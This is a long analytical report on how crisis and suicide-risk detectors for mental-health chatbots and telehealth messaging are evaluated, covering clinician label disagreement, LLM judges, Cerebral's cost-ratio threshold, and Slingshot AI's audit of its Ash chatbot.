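The choice of labels has also changed the miss rate in a real study. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters labelled 94 items from conversations with chatbots and agreed about crisis resources on 80 of them. When the researchers replaced the first rater's labels with the second's, none of their conclusions changed direction, but some figures changed. The largest change, 9.8 percentage points, was in how often an LLM judge missed problems with crisis resources.

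Experts also need a definition of a crisis before they can vote. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes rape, domestic violence, child abuse and sexual harassment alongside suicidal thoughts. A detector built only for suicide risk would miss many of the other cases.

### Asking the same model again

A system can also have a label for uncertain cases. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the model could label a Reddit post "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate", with the last reserved for real uncertainty. Up to three agents assessed each post in turn, and a post that none of them could resolve went to a clinician.

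In the adaptive versions, each agent queried the model repeatedly and stopped when one label was clearly ahead of the others. If the agent used up its budget of calls first, it passed the post on without guessing. Budgets of 10 and 50 calls were too small to separate three labels, so every post went to a clinician. That would prevent misses but save no one any time. With budgets of 75 to 150 calls, clinicians received no more than 2.4% of the posts.

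The extra calls did not reduce the misses. Every version labeled the same five SuicideWatch posts "safe", whether it called the model once or averaged almost 80 calls per post. The method mathematically guarantees that an agent will rarely settle on the wrong label, but "wrong" here means different from the label the model would give most often. If the model consistently misreads a post, each call will make the system more confident in the incorrect label, and the post will never reach a clinician. Sampling measures the model's inconsistency but not the disagreement among clinicians.

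The researchers read the five posts and found that two of the writers expressed great distress but explicitly denied suicidal intent. A third was a caregiver asking how to help someone else. The other two expressed distress indirectly, without meeting the explicit criteria in the prompt. The reference answers were based on the forum's name, so all five posts counted as crises.

Removing the caregiver's post lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8% (4 of 49), and removing the two denials as well lowers it to 4% (2 of 47). However, people at risk sometimes deny it, and a clinician might well want to follow up on those posts. The researchers partly blame annotation quality for the misses, but also acknowledge that a clinician would recognise a broader range of signals than the prompt described. A broader prompt might therefore catch some of the five missed posts, as it did in Zurich, but with more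 false alarms.

Forum labels may also inflate the study's 23% false-alarm rate, since some people writing in the forums counted as safe may have been suicidal. If the system failed to flag any of them, those misses would count as correct decisions, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

The study also tested the system on 161 examples related to suicide and self-harm from Aegis 2.0. The miss rate stayed between 28% and 30% however many times the system queried the model. Some of the apparent misses were appropriate chatbot refusals that annotators had labelled unsafe.

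### How often an LLM judge misses what clinicians see

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many evaluators have a language model apply the labels. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared language-model ratings with clinicians' ratings. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark that grades how chatbots respond to simulated users, some of them suicidal. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The most serious rating was "High Potential for Harm". GPT-4o then rated the same conversations using the same rubric.

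In 61 of 1,350 comparisons with an individual clinician's rating (4.5%), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and GPT-4o gave a milder rating. In 53 (3.9%), GPT-4o rated it as high and the clinician did not. Both percentages use all 1,350 comparisons as the denominator, which makes the two kinds of error look rare and nearly balanced. The journal version of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians gave the most serious rating 322 times. GPT-4o gave a milder rating in about 19% of those cases (61 of 322). It gave the most serious rating in about 6% of the 868 cases where clinicians chose one of the two milder categories.

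Against the clinicians' consensus, the sensitivity of four judge models for high potential for harm ranged from 77.4% to 84.9%, so they missed between 15% and 23% of the responses that clinicians considered most dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the consensus, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the lowest sensitivity. GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity and an agreement of 0.78. The differences in agreement are small enough to be due to chance, and they give no reason to choose a judge by agreement if the aim is to find dangerous responses.

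Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 and barely changed when GPT-4o was included as a fourth rater, so GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another. Its errors could still be serious, because the clinicians' own disagreements were not minor. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians, they chose opposite ends of the scale, with one rating the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as potentially very harmful.

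The clinicians split two to one on about a quarter of the labels (113 of 450). The psychologist whom the researchers treated as the expert was outvoted only seven times, so using that psychologist's ratings instead of the majority's lowered GPT-4o's agreement only from 0.81 to 0.80. A rule that flagged risk whenever any clinician did could have changed the results much more.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and they trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. This probably helped them agree and may partly explain why they did so much better than the three psychiatrists. It also means their consensus could differ from that of clinicians elsewhere.

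Labels can also be wrong when the users are simulated. The researchers had assigned each user a level of suicide risk, but clinicians who read the conversations chose a different level 28% of the time, and in about nine in ten of those cases they chose a lower one. An evaluator who used the assigned levels as the reference would count some cases as high-risk that clinicians would not.

Each judge's ratings were also very similar across five runs, with agreement between 0.92 and 0.98. As with the Reddit posts, a consistent judge can still miss the same dangerous reply every time.

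### A cautious detector beside the chatbot

To address the trade-off, the Zurich team proposes changing what a flag does. In their "emergency mode", a very sensitive detector checks every turn of the conversation separately from the model that talks to the user. When the detector flags a possible crisis, the chatbot continues to offer support under stricter safety rules instead of breaking off the conversation. The detector took less than a second on average, so it could run during a live conversation.

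The proposal makes sense because a false alarm that only makes the chatbot more careful for a while does little harm, so the threshold can be low. A second check with a higher threshold could then determine whether to alert a person. Running the detector separately also means it may still work when a user talks the chatbot into playing along. But if the detector and the chatbot use the same underlying model, they may misread the same hints.

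The experiment measured how well and how fast the detector worked, but not whether emergency mode helps people. Because the detector checks every turn, false alarms accumulate over a conversation. If each harmless turn had a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, independent of the other turns, 64% of harmless 20-turn conversations would enter emergency mode at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The true figure would probably be lower, since errors within a conversation tend to occur together. Even so, if the stricter rules make the chatbot stilted or repetitive, many people who were never in danger would notice.

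Real alerts can also be common. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental-health chatbot backed by clinicians, 172 of 650 users with clinical symptoms (26.5%) triggered at least one alert within 30 days. Of these, 133 had screened positive on a questionnaire, and the other 39 were identified through later questionnaires or what they told the chatbot. A service for such users would need a plan for responding to alerts from about a quarter of them, plus any extra flags from a detector set to miss nothing.

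*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* describes a detector that flagged more readily and ran alongside human moderators. It caught 12,602 of the 14,401 cases in which moderators began their suicide-risk procedure, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and raised 14,735 false alarms. More than half its flags were wrong by the moderators' standard, though there were only about 1.2 false alarms for each case caught. Its decisions matched the moderators' 90.3% of the time, slightly less than the 91.5% that a system would score by never flagging anyone.

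Those figures are based on the assumption that the moderators' decisions were correct. The detector was meant to prompt the moderators, so some of them may have begun the procedure because of a flag, which would make the detector's sensitivity look higher than it was. If the detector and the moderator both missed a person's risk, the detector's result would count as correct.

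## A telehealth service that priced one miss at twenty false alarms

Developers rarely publish how heavily they weighted a miss against a false alarm when setting a threshold, but the team that built a crisis detector for the telehealth company Cerebral did. Crisis Message Detector 1 went live in 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a word list and a simple statistical model instead of a language model. Readers can still use the published figures to check whether the team's weighting, its threshold and a month of live results are consistent.

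Cerebral's patients could message their care team about anything from rescheduling an appointment to suicidal thoughts. Support staff read every message, but responses took more than nine hours on average. The detector was meant to bring crises to a team of specialists sooner. A filter first passed on only messages containing at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". A logistic regression then scored each of these messages by adding up the weights it gave to the phrases in it and converting the total into a probability. Every ten minutes, the system posted the high-scoring messages to a Slack channel, where the specialists marked each flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

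A crisis meant possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also counted as crises, so the labels themselves were cautious.

### Asking staff for a cost ratio

In a survey, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many wrongly flagged messages they would be willing to review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis. The group then discussed the answers and settled on 20.

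The team describes this approach as based on regret. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) sets out a more formal version. A doctor rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret withholding a treatment the patient needed, then how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. Ratings of 60 and 30 mean that the first error is twice as bad as the second, which sets the threshold for treating at a one-in-three chance that the patient needs it.

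To express Cerebral's ratio on those scales, someone would have to rate a miss at 100 and a false alarm at 5. Small changes in the false-alarm rating would then change the ratio a lot, since a rating of 4 gives 25 to 1 and a rating of 1 gives 100 to 1. Asking directly for a number of messages avoids this problem, but people who imagine reviewing messages will think of their own time, while a question about regret could also remind them of a patient upset by a needless call.

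The six respondents were also an odd group to decide how many false alarms one miss was worth. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argues that a model's end users should choose the cutoff, rather than its builders. At Cerebral, the end users were the clinical teams. The six included data scientists but no patients. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements of benefit and harm tend to differ from those of patients, whose views ultimately matter more.

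Patients might not have chosen a lower ratio. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports interviews with 58 people about software that would warn of a relapse. Several worried less about false alarms than about misses, because they expected a clinician to call and they could explain that they were fine. Others feared that clinicians would believe a false alert, and that patients would then face blame, unnecessary treatment or a fear of relapse that could itself make them ill. The same person could therefore choose very different ratios for alerts that lead to a phone call and alerts that change treatment.

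Clinicians and patients also worry about different harms. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported interviews and surveys about suicide-risk models for young people in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*. Clinicians' concerns included legal liability and extra demand for mental health services, while patients and caregivers were concerned about consent, privacy and people avoiding health care afterwards. A survey about review time covers none of the patients' concerns.

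The ratio also depends on what happens after a miss. According to Cerebral's *Leveraging Data Science for Rapid Response to Mental Health Crises*, staff would continue to view every message after the launch, so a person would usually notice a missed crisis some hours later. On a chatbot that nobody else monitors, no one may ever notice it, so an operator who copied Cerebral's 20 to 1 ratio would probably give misses too little weight.

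### From 20 to 1 to a threshold of 0.01

Under the threshold rule from the first section, a ratio of 20 to 1 gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.048. The detector's published threshold was 0.01. If its probabilities had been accurate, that threshold would have implied that one miss was as bad as 99 false alarms.

The gap arose because Swaminathan and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the lowest weighted total of errors, counting each miss as 20 false alarms, instead of using the formula. The two methods give the same threshold only when the model is well calibrated, and this one was poorly calibrated on the labelled messages. Its calibration slope on the test set was 0.48, where 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with low scores too low and high scores too high. Messages scored at 1% were probably crises more than 1% of the time, so a lower threshold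 made sense.

A few unusual messages could also have moved the threshold. Lowering it from 0.048 to 0.01 is worthwhile if it catches one more crisis and adds fewer than 20 false alarms. The training set had only 225 crises, so one or two with very low scores could have been enough to justify the change.

The detector did poorly on the first test set, in which 158 of the 481 labelled messages were crises. The published rates imply that it flagged nearly every message, missing two crises and raising about 285 false alarms, a specificity of 12%. Counting each miss as 20 false alarms, its weighted error total is 325, compared with 323 for flagging every message.

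*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a classifier is better than flagging everyone only if the share of crises among the messages it leaves unflagged is below the threshold set by the cost ratio. Here, two of the roughly 40 unflagged messages were crises, or 5%, just above the 4.8% threshold. With so few messages, one fewer missed crisis would reverse the comparison, but the detector was clearly saving reviewers very little work.

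### A month of live messages

The detector performed much better in live use. In October 2022, 32,803 patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which were crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.975 and a positive predictive value of 0.66. The table compares the detector with simpler policies, using approximate counts calculated from the published rates and the team's list of 17 misses.

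| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Weighted total at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 17 | 280 | 620 |
| Word filter alone | 4 | 9,240 | 9,320 |
| Never flag | 559 | 0 | 11,180 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 101,912 | 101,912 |

The word filter alone would barely have been worth using, because it passed about 17 harmless messages for every crisis. The regression removed nearly all of those false alarms but added 13 misses.

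The reported specificity of 0.97 covers only the 9,795 messages that passed the filter. The other 92,676 never received a score. Over all the messages, specificity was about 99.7%, with daily figures between 99.4% and 99.9%. Applying 0.97 to the whole month's traffic would give an estimate of about 3,000 false alarms, more than ten times the actual number.

### Why specificity rose from 12% to 97%

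Swaminathan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to how they had collected the earlier messages. Crises were so rare that a random sample of 596 messages containing a filter term yielded only 17. To find more, the team labelled messages that patients had sent in the seven days before a recorded crisis. This added 606 messages, of which 365 were crises. The other 241 came from people close to a crisis, and many of these messages would be hard to distinguish from real crisis messages. Live traffic had far more messages that were easy to rule out, such as "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

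This can explain only part of the change. The 241 difficult messages made up 29% of the non-crises in the labelled data. The other 71% came from the random sample, so they were the same kind of message the regression scored in live use. If the random split gave the test set its expected share, about 95 of its 323 non-crises were difficult and 228 were ordinary. Even if the detector wrongly flagged all 95 difficult messages, it must also have flagged about 190 of the 228 ordinary ones, or 83%, compared with 3% in live use.

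The figures would fit better if the threshold in live use had been higher than 0.01. The median score for non-crisis messages in October was 0.019, and a quarter scored above 0.069. At a threshold of 0.01, the detector would have flagged more than half of them. To flag only 3%, it would have needed a threshold above 0.069, which in a well-calibrated model means treating one miss as equal to fewer than about 14 false alarms. Swaminathan and colleagues report 0.01 for both tests, so either one of the published figures is wrong or the scores and the flags came from different versions of the model. The second explanation is possible because the team retrained the model on all 1,202 labelled messages before launch.

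The team's check does not settle what caused the improvement. They removed non-crisis messages from the October data until crises were as common as in the first test, and the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.82, matching the earlier result. But the AUC doesn't depend on how common crises are, so removing non-crisis messages at random should leave it roughly unchanged. The team called the removed messages "true negatives". If they removed only messages that the detector had handled correctly, the remaining set would have been harder to classify whatever the cause of the improvement.

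### Why two-thirds of the flags could be right

Cerebral's staff said they would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss. That seems hard to reconcile with the detector's positive predictive value of 66%, which means they saw only about one false alarm for every two crises it caught.

The twenty-to-one ratio applies to the marginal flag, the lowest-risk message that the detector still flags. The positive predictive value is an average over all the flags, most of which can be far above the threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the difference with police searches. Suppose some drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches. If the riskier drivers had a 50% chance instead,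 officers using the same threshold would find it in 50% of their searches.

Crisis messages can be divided in much the same way. A patient who writes "I have so many suicidal thoughts" is almost certainly in crisis by Cerebral's definition, and one who asks to move an appointment almost certainly isn't. If few messages fall in between, a detector can have a very low threshold and still be right most of the time.

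The ovarian cancer model from the first section shows both quantities in real data. At the 6% threshold that Wynants and colleagues derived, 64% of the flagged patients had cancer. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 6% would flag about 57 more patients in every 1,000, of whom only about four, or 7%, would have cancer. Those 57 are the marginal flags, and their hit rate is close to the 6% threshold, as it should be.

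Cerebral's detector was better than never flagging anyone. Hoessly proves that this is true whenever the positive predictive value, here 66%, exceeds a minimum, which is 4.8% when one miss counts as much as twenty false alarms. But the 66% doesn't show whether the detector flagged enough messages. Catching the 13 crises that the regression missed would have justified up to 260 more false alarms, nearly doubling the number of messages that staff reviewed. Flagging everything that passed the filter would have added about 9,000 false alarms, or nearly 700 for each extra crisis. The best threshold could lie anywhere between the one the team used and one that flags everything. To find it, the team could have labelled a sample of messages that scored just below its threshold and lowered the threshold if more than one in 21 turned out to be a crisis.

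### How many alerts reviewers can handle

The detector raised about 26 flags a day, of which nine were false alarms. That is a light load for a crisis team, and much lighter than weighting one miss as heavily as twenty false alarms might suggest. During a week-long pilot, Cerebral counted just over 500 flags among 60,000 messages, about the same rate.

Other alert systems can create far more work, even when one miss still counts as much as twenty false alarms. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) applied a model to the health records of patients who made 1.4 million mental health visits in northern California. The model predicted suicide attempts within 90 days, which is much harder than recognising a crisis in someone's words. The paper then estimated how many visits a day would trigger an alert across the region.

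| Visits that trigger an alert | Median alerts per weekday |
|---|---|
| Highest 5% of risk scores | 162 |
| Highest 1% | 14 |
| Highest 0.5% | 4 |

At the 5% setting, the model caught 41% of the visits that preceded an attempt, and 6.4% of its alerts were correct. That is about 15 false alarms for each correct alert, so the alerts as a group would still be worth having if one miss counts as much as twenty false alarms. But that 6.4% is an average only slightly above the 4.8% threshold, and the lowest-scoring alerts were probably below it. An evaluator using Cerebral's 20-to-1 ratio should therefore consider a stricter setting for this model, whereas Cerebral's average gave no reason for one.

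Workload also depends on how a service handles repeated alerts about the same person. Counting only patients' first visits cut the median number of daily alerts at the 5% setting from 162 to two. A service that limited alerts to first visits would save most of the work but would not alert anyone when a patient's risk rose later. Kline-Simon and colleagues add that some alerts would flag risks the treating clinician had already noticed.

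### How many crises the detector missed

Swaminathan and colleagues give two incompatible figures for how many crises the word filter missed. Their table of message characteristics lists 28 crises among the messages that the filter set aside. Their analysis of failures lists four, along with 13 missed by the regression. The filter's published sensitivity of 0.993 agrees with the lower figure.

| Crises missed by the filter | Total misses | Sensitivity | Weighted total at 20 to 1 |
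|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 of 559 | 97.0% | 620 |
| 28 | 41 of 557 | 92.6% | 1,100 |

The choice between the two makes little difference to whether Cerebral should have used the detector, since even the higher total is a tenth of the total for never flagging. It matters more for deciding what to improve. If the filter missed only four crises, the regression caused most of the misses, but if it missed 28, the word list did. The four messages in the failure analysis included phrases like "tired of being alive" and "not exist", which the list lacked. Those messages never reached the regression, so improving it would not have caught them.

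Both figures also depend on staff noticing what the detector missed. Cerebral's policy required support staff to pass every crisis to the specialists, who recorded the misses in a spreadsheet, so Swaminathan and colleagues expected the reporting to be reliable. They counted every unrecorded message as a correct decision. If one in a thousand of the unflagged messages was a crisis that nobody reported, there would be about 100 more misses, and sensitivity would fall to 82%.

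### Faster triage

The clearest benefit was speed. In October, the daily median time from a patient's message to triage by a specialist ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for the detector, which ran every ten minutes. Once a message appeared in Slack, a specialist typically marked it within a minute.

The earlier nine hours and the new ten minutes are only roughly comparable. The nine hours is an average for chat messages, which a few very long waits can raise, while the ten minutes is a median. The new figure also leaves out crises that the detector missed, which had to wait for support staff. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

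A message counted as triaged once a specialist had reviewed it and pressed a button. The study did not measure how soon someone spoke to the patient, or whether patients were safer as a result. The 20 to 1 weighting therefore assumes a benefit from catching a crisis early that has not been measured. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest studying hospital admissions and emergency visits next.

### Clinicians responding to a chatbot's alerts

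In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026), about a quarter of a mental-health chatbot's users triggered an alert, and the researchers recorded whether clinicians reached those people and what they found. They recruited two groups of US adults through websites that pay research participants. In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) reported some thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead on a standard depression questionnaire, and each of these answers triggered an alert. The second group had 650 people, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the researchers also monitored their conversations.

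After a conversation ended, Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole transcript and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. It could use summaries of earlier conversations as context, but a summary alone could not trigger an alert. Alerts went to clinicians through Slack, as at Cerebral. The clinicians then called the person and assessed the risk themselves.

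In the second group, 172 people triggered 284 alerts over 30 days, 234 from questionnaires and 50 from conversations. That is about 437 alerts a month per 1,000 users, about 77 of them from conversations, compared with about 25 flags per 1,000 patients at Cerebral. The difference mostly reflects who received the questionnaire and how little it took to trigger an alert.

Clinicians first tried to reach the person an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert. If nobody answered, they emailed a list of resources and made up to three more calls over the next three days. They reached 73 of the 172 people (42%). In the first group, where they relied on phone calls and email, they had reached only 31%. In the second group, 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text message.

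Alerts from conversations were also harder to staff. The researchers offered the questionnaire only while clinicians were on duty, which by the second phase meant 24 hours a day, five days a week. Only 1% of questionnaire alerts came at the weekend, compared with 16% of those from conversations. People may mention suicide in a conversation at any time, so a service that monitors conversations needs clinicians available at all hours.

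Whether an alert was a false alarm depends on what the clinicians were looking for. They completed 71 assessments with a short suicide-risk questionnaire. In 41 (58%), the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but in only one did the person report thoughts of suicide at that moment. Most of the alerts that led to an assessment were right if the purpose was to find people who might benefit from talking with a clinician. If the purpose was to find people in immediate danger, one was right and 70 were false alarms, although with a single case the true share of correct alerts could be as high as 7.6%.

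The assessments also cover only people who answered. The person who reported current suicidal thoughts had triggered an alert at the start of the study but did not answer calls, texts or emails. A month later, the person triggered another alert and replied by text, describing a concrete plan. The clinician asked a local crisis service to check on them, and police made contact in person. The person denied any intent to die by suicide and was not taken to hospital. The first alert would count as a success if only the detector were measured, even though it took a month for anyone to reach the person.

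Seven people who had triggered alerts gave interviews. They generally welcomed the call, but several were surprised by it, and one was uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger. The researchers caution that people may have played down suicidal thoughts because they knew a clinician might call.

The largest remaining gap in the evidence is how often the monitor misses risk in conversations. On a separate set of conversations labelled by experts, it caught all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and raised two false alarms among 309 others, but the researchers had left ambiguous conversations out of the comparison. Clinicians also reread the study's own conversations for missed risk and found none. They read only those of users who had already triggered an alert, so nobody checked what the other 478 users had told the chatbot.

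## An audit of 20,000 real conversations with a therapy chatbot

Staff at a live service normally read only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, so they learn how many flags were wrong but not how many cases it missed. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, of which 100 need escalation, and its classifier flags 60 of those and 40 others. Staff who read every flagged conversation will learn that 60% of the flags were right. They will find none of the 40 missed cases, which are scattered among 9,900 unflagged conversations at a rate of about one in 250. Sensitivity calculated from their records would be 100%, when the true figure is 60%. Statisticians call this verification bias.

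A service can rely on staff to report misses, as Cerebral did, but then it counts only the ones someone noticed. It can also review a random sample of all its conversations, which is slow when crises are rare. It is faster to run a second detector and review the conversations that only it flags, but this doesn't find crises that both detectors missed.

Slingshot AI, a New York startup, used both a random sample and a second detector to audit its mental-health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* describes the results.

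### From 20,000 conversations to three misses

Ash can respond to a crisis in two ways. Slingshot trained the chatbot itself to recognise suicide and self-harm risk and refer the user to the 988 crisis line or a local equivalent. A separate classifier reads the user's messages without seeing the chatbot's replies. Its first stage flags messages broadly, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. An end-to-end miss is a risk case in which the user got neither the banner nor crisis resources from the chatbot.

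The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged a September conversation if at least one of the four assessments was positive, and a December conversation if at least three were. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had not, and a third settled their disagreements.

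| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as risk cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| End-to-end misses | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians working from the judge's list had to read about four conversations to find each of the 80 cases the classifier missed, compared with about 250 if they had read conversations at random.

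The drop from three end-to-end misses to none is not good evidence that Ash improved. If three misses were distributed at random among the 80 confirmed cases, all three would fall in September about 17% of the time.

All three misses involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user ended the conversation with "SH", which the clinicians thought could mean self-harm. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed a user's urge to self-harm without offering crisis resources. That user had received resources a week earlier, received them again three days later, and said in feedback that the urge had gone away.

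### How the denominator sets the miss rate

The same three misses can produce very different rates. The researchers report the first two rates below, and the others follow from their counts.

| Three misses as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Apparent risk cases (456 caught by the classifier, 80 confirmed by clinicians) | 536 | 0.56% |
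| Expected risk cases, if 1% of conversations carry risk | 200 | 1.5% |
| Confirmed risk cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The miss rate per conversation is tiny mainly because few conversations involve risk. If 1% do, a chatbot with no safeguards would have a rate of only 1%.

The 0.38% is harder to interpret because its denominator includes 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk for Ash to miss. The researchers defined their main measure differently, as the share of clinician-confirmed risk conversations in which the user got no crisis resources. By that definition the rate is 3 out of 80, or 3.75% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.6%), about ten times the reported figure.

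The 3.75% figure measures how often the chatbot fails after the classifier has failed. It leaves out every case the classifier caught, so it isn't the system's overall miss rate. For a user in crisis, the overall rate is probably closer to the 0.56% or 1.5% in the table, plus any cases the judge missed.

The classifier did much worse on its own. Among the conversations that the judge flagged, it missed 80 of at most 536 risk cases, or at least 15%. The true share is probably higher. No clinician checked the 456 cases that the classifier caught, and some of them probably involved no current risk, because the banner can appear when a user mentions suicidal thoughts from the past.

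A random sample described below suggests that about 1% of the 20,000 conversations, or 200, carried risk. If so, the classifier missed 40% of them. The estimate is rough. If the true number were about 430, the upper end of the plausible range, the classifier would have missed 19%.

These figures also suggest that many of the classifier's 456 flags may have been false alarms. If there were 200 risk cases and the classifier missed 80, at most 120 flags were correct, or about a quarter. With 430 risk cases, up to three-quarters could have been correct. The audit measured only misses, so it can't narrow this range.

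### What the judge was told to look for

The judge's instructions also affect what counts as a miss. They describe false positives as "deeply harmful" because a wrongly flagged user may feel misunderstood and lose trust. Under these instructions, the judge should not flag self-harm urges that the user is resisting with coping strategies. It should usually leave a conversation unflagged if the user has passive thoughts of death but explicitly promises not to act on them.

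Some clinicians would offer a helpline in both situations. In the main audit, the psychologists could not overrule the judge on such conversations because they read only those it had flagged.

The prompt may also have biased the judge. The judge is first told that the live classifier may or may not have flagged the transcript, and later that the classifier did not flag it. The second statement was false for at least 456 conversations and could have made the judge less likely to identify risk.

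### Six risk cases in a random sample

Clinicians looked for cases the judge had missed by reading 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the judge had classified them. They found six risk cases. Using the stricter December rule, the judge had flagged all six, along with five conversations that involved no risk. Ash had given crisis resources in all six risk cases.

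The researchers used the rule of three to work out how high the miss rate could still be. If a share p of all conversations are end-to-end misses, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in 600 conversations, the upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. This rule puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. The confidence intervals given for other tests, such as the one for 21 catches out of 21, put 2.5% at each end. Using that split here would change the 3 to about 3.7.

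The researchers applied the rule correctly, since the sample was random and clinicians read every conversation in it. But the bound is a share of all conversations, including those without risk. If 1% of conversations carried risk and Ash missed risk in 0.5% of all conversations, it would have missed half of the conversations that carried risk.

The sample provides little evidence about those people because it contained only six cases that Ash could have missed. The judge caught all six, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity that starts at 54%. The same interval applies to the chatbot's crisis responses. Even if 60 of the 20,000 conversations had been end-to-end misses, twenty times the number found, a random sample of 600 would have contained none of them about 16% of the time.

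The 0.5% bound corresponds to 100 misses in 20,000 conversations, whereas the 0.38% from the main audit is three misses in 800 flagged conversations. The researchers point out that the two percentages are of the same order of magnitude, but the similarity is misleading because the totals are so different.

### Misses that both the judge and the chatbot could share

The researchers also checked conversations that fell just below the judge's threshold. In September, 318 conversations received one or two positive verdicts out of four, and none was an end-to-end miss. By the rule of three, the miss rate in this group is below about 0.94%.

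Checking the borderline verdicts was sensible because a judge's misses are easiest to find there. The check also suggests that the stricter December rule caused few extra misses, and all three known misses had received at least three positive verdicts. But the other 9,424 September conversations received no positive verdicts. If a judge consistently misreads a hint, the conversation will end up in that group, just as the multi-agent pipeline kept labelling the same five SuicideWatch posts "safe" however often it queried the model.

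To allow for cases the judge missed, the researchers divided the three misses by the judge's sensitivity. This gives 3 if the judge catches everything and about 5.5 if it catches only 54%. The calculation assumes that Ash fails at the same rate whether or not the judge detects the risk. This is doubtful because the judge probably misses the vaguest conversations, which the chatbot is also most likely to misread.

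The range can be much wider without that assumption. The clinicians found no risk cases among 589 randomly chosen conversations that the judge had left unflagged. By the rule of three, up to 0.51% of unflagged conversations could still carry risk, or about 100 of the roughly 19,500 that the judge would leave unflagged under the December rule. If there were 100 and Ash failed to respond in half of them, the total would be 53 misses, not 5.5. Nothing in the audit suggests Ash did this badly, but the audit can't rule it out.

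### How many conversations a convincing test would take

An evaluator who wants to put a limit on the miss rate needs enough risk cases, however many conversations it takes to find them. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of risk cases, the evaluator needs about 300 of them without a single miss. At a prevalence of 1%, that means reading about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations. More generally,

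conversations needed = 3 / (miss rate to rule out × prevalence).

The last column uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

| Miss rate to rule out | Risk cases needed, with no misses | Conversations at 1% prevalence | Users at 0.15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 | 40,000 |
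| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 200,000 |

A clinician spending five minutes on each conversation would need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 of them, more than a year of full-time work. A second reader would double the total hours.

A good system could also fail the test. If its true miss rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 risk cases. After one miss, the evaluator would need about 474 risk cases in total, or about 47,000 conversations, to support the same claim.

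Slingshot could have clinicians read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught and record whether the chatbot would have given crisis resources without the banner. This would test the chatbot on many more risk cases and show how many of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Clinicians could also read conversations that the classifier flagged and the judge did not, since any real crisis among them is a case the judge missed. Neither check would find a crisis that both the classifier and the judge missed, so clinicians would still need to read a random sample of conversations.

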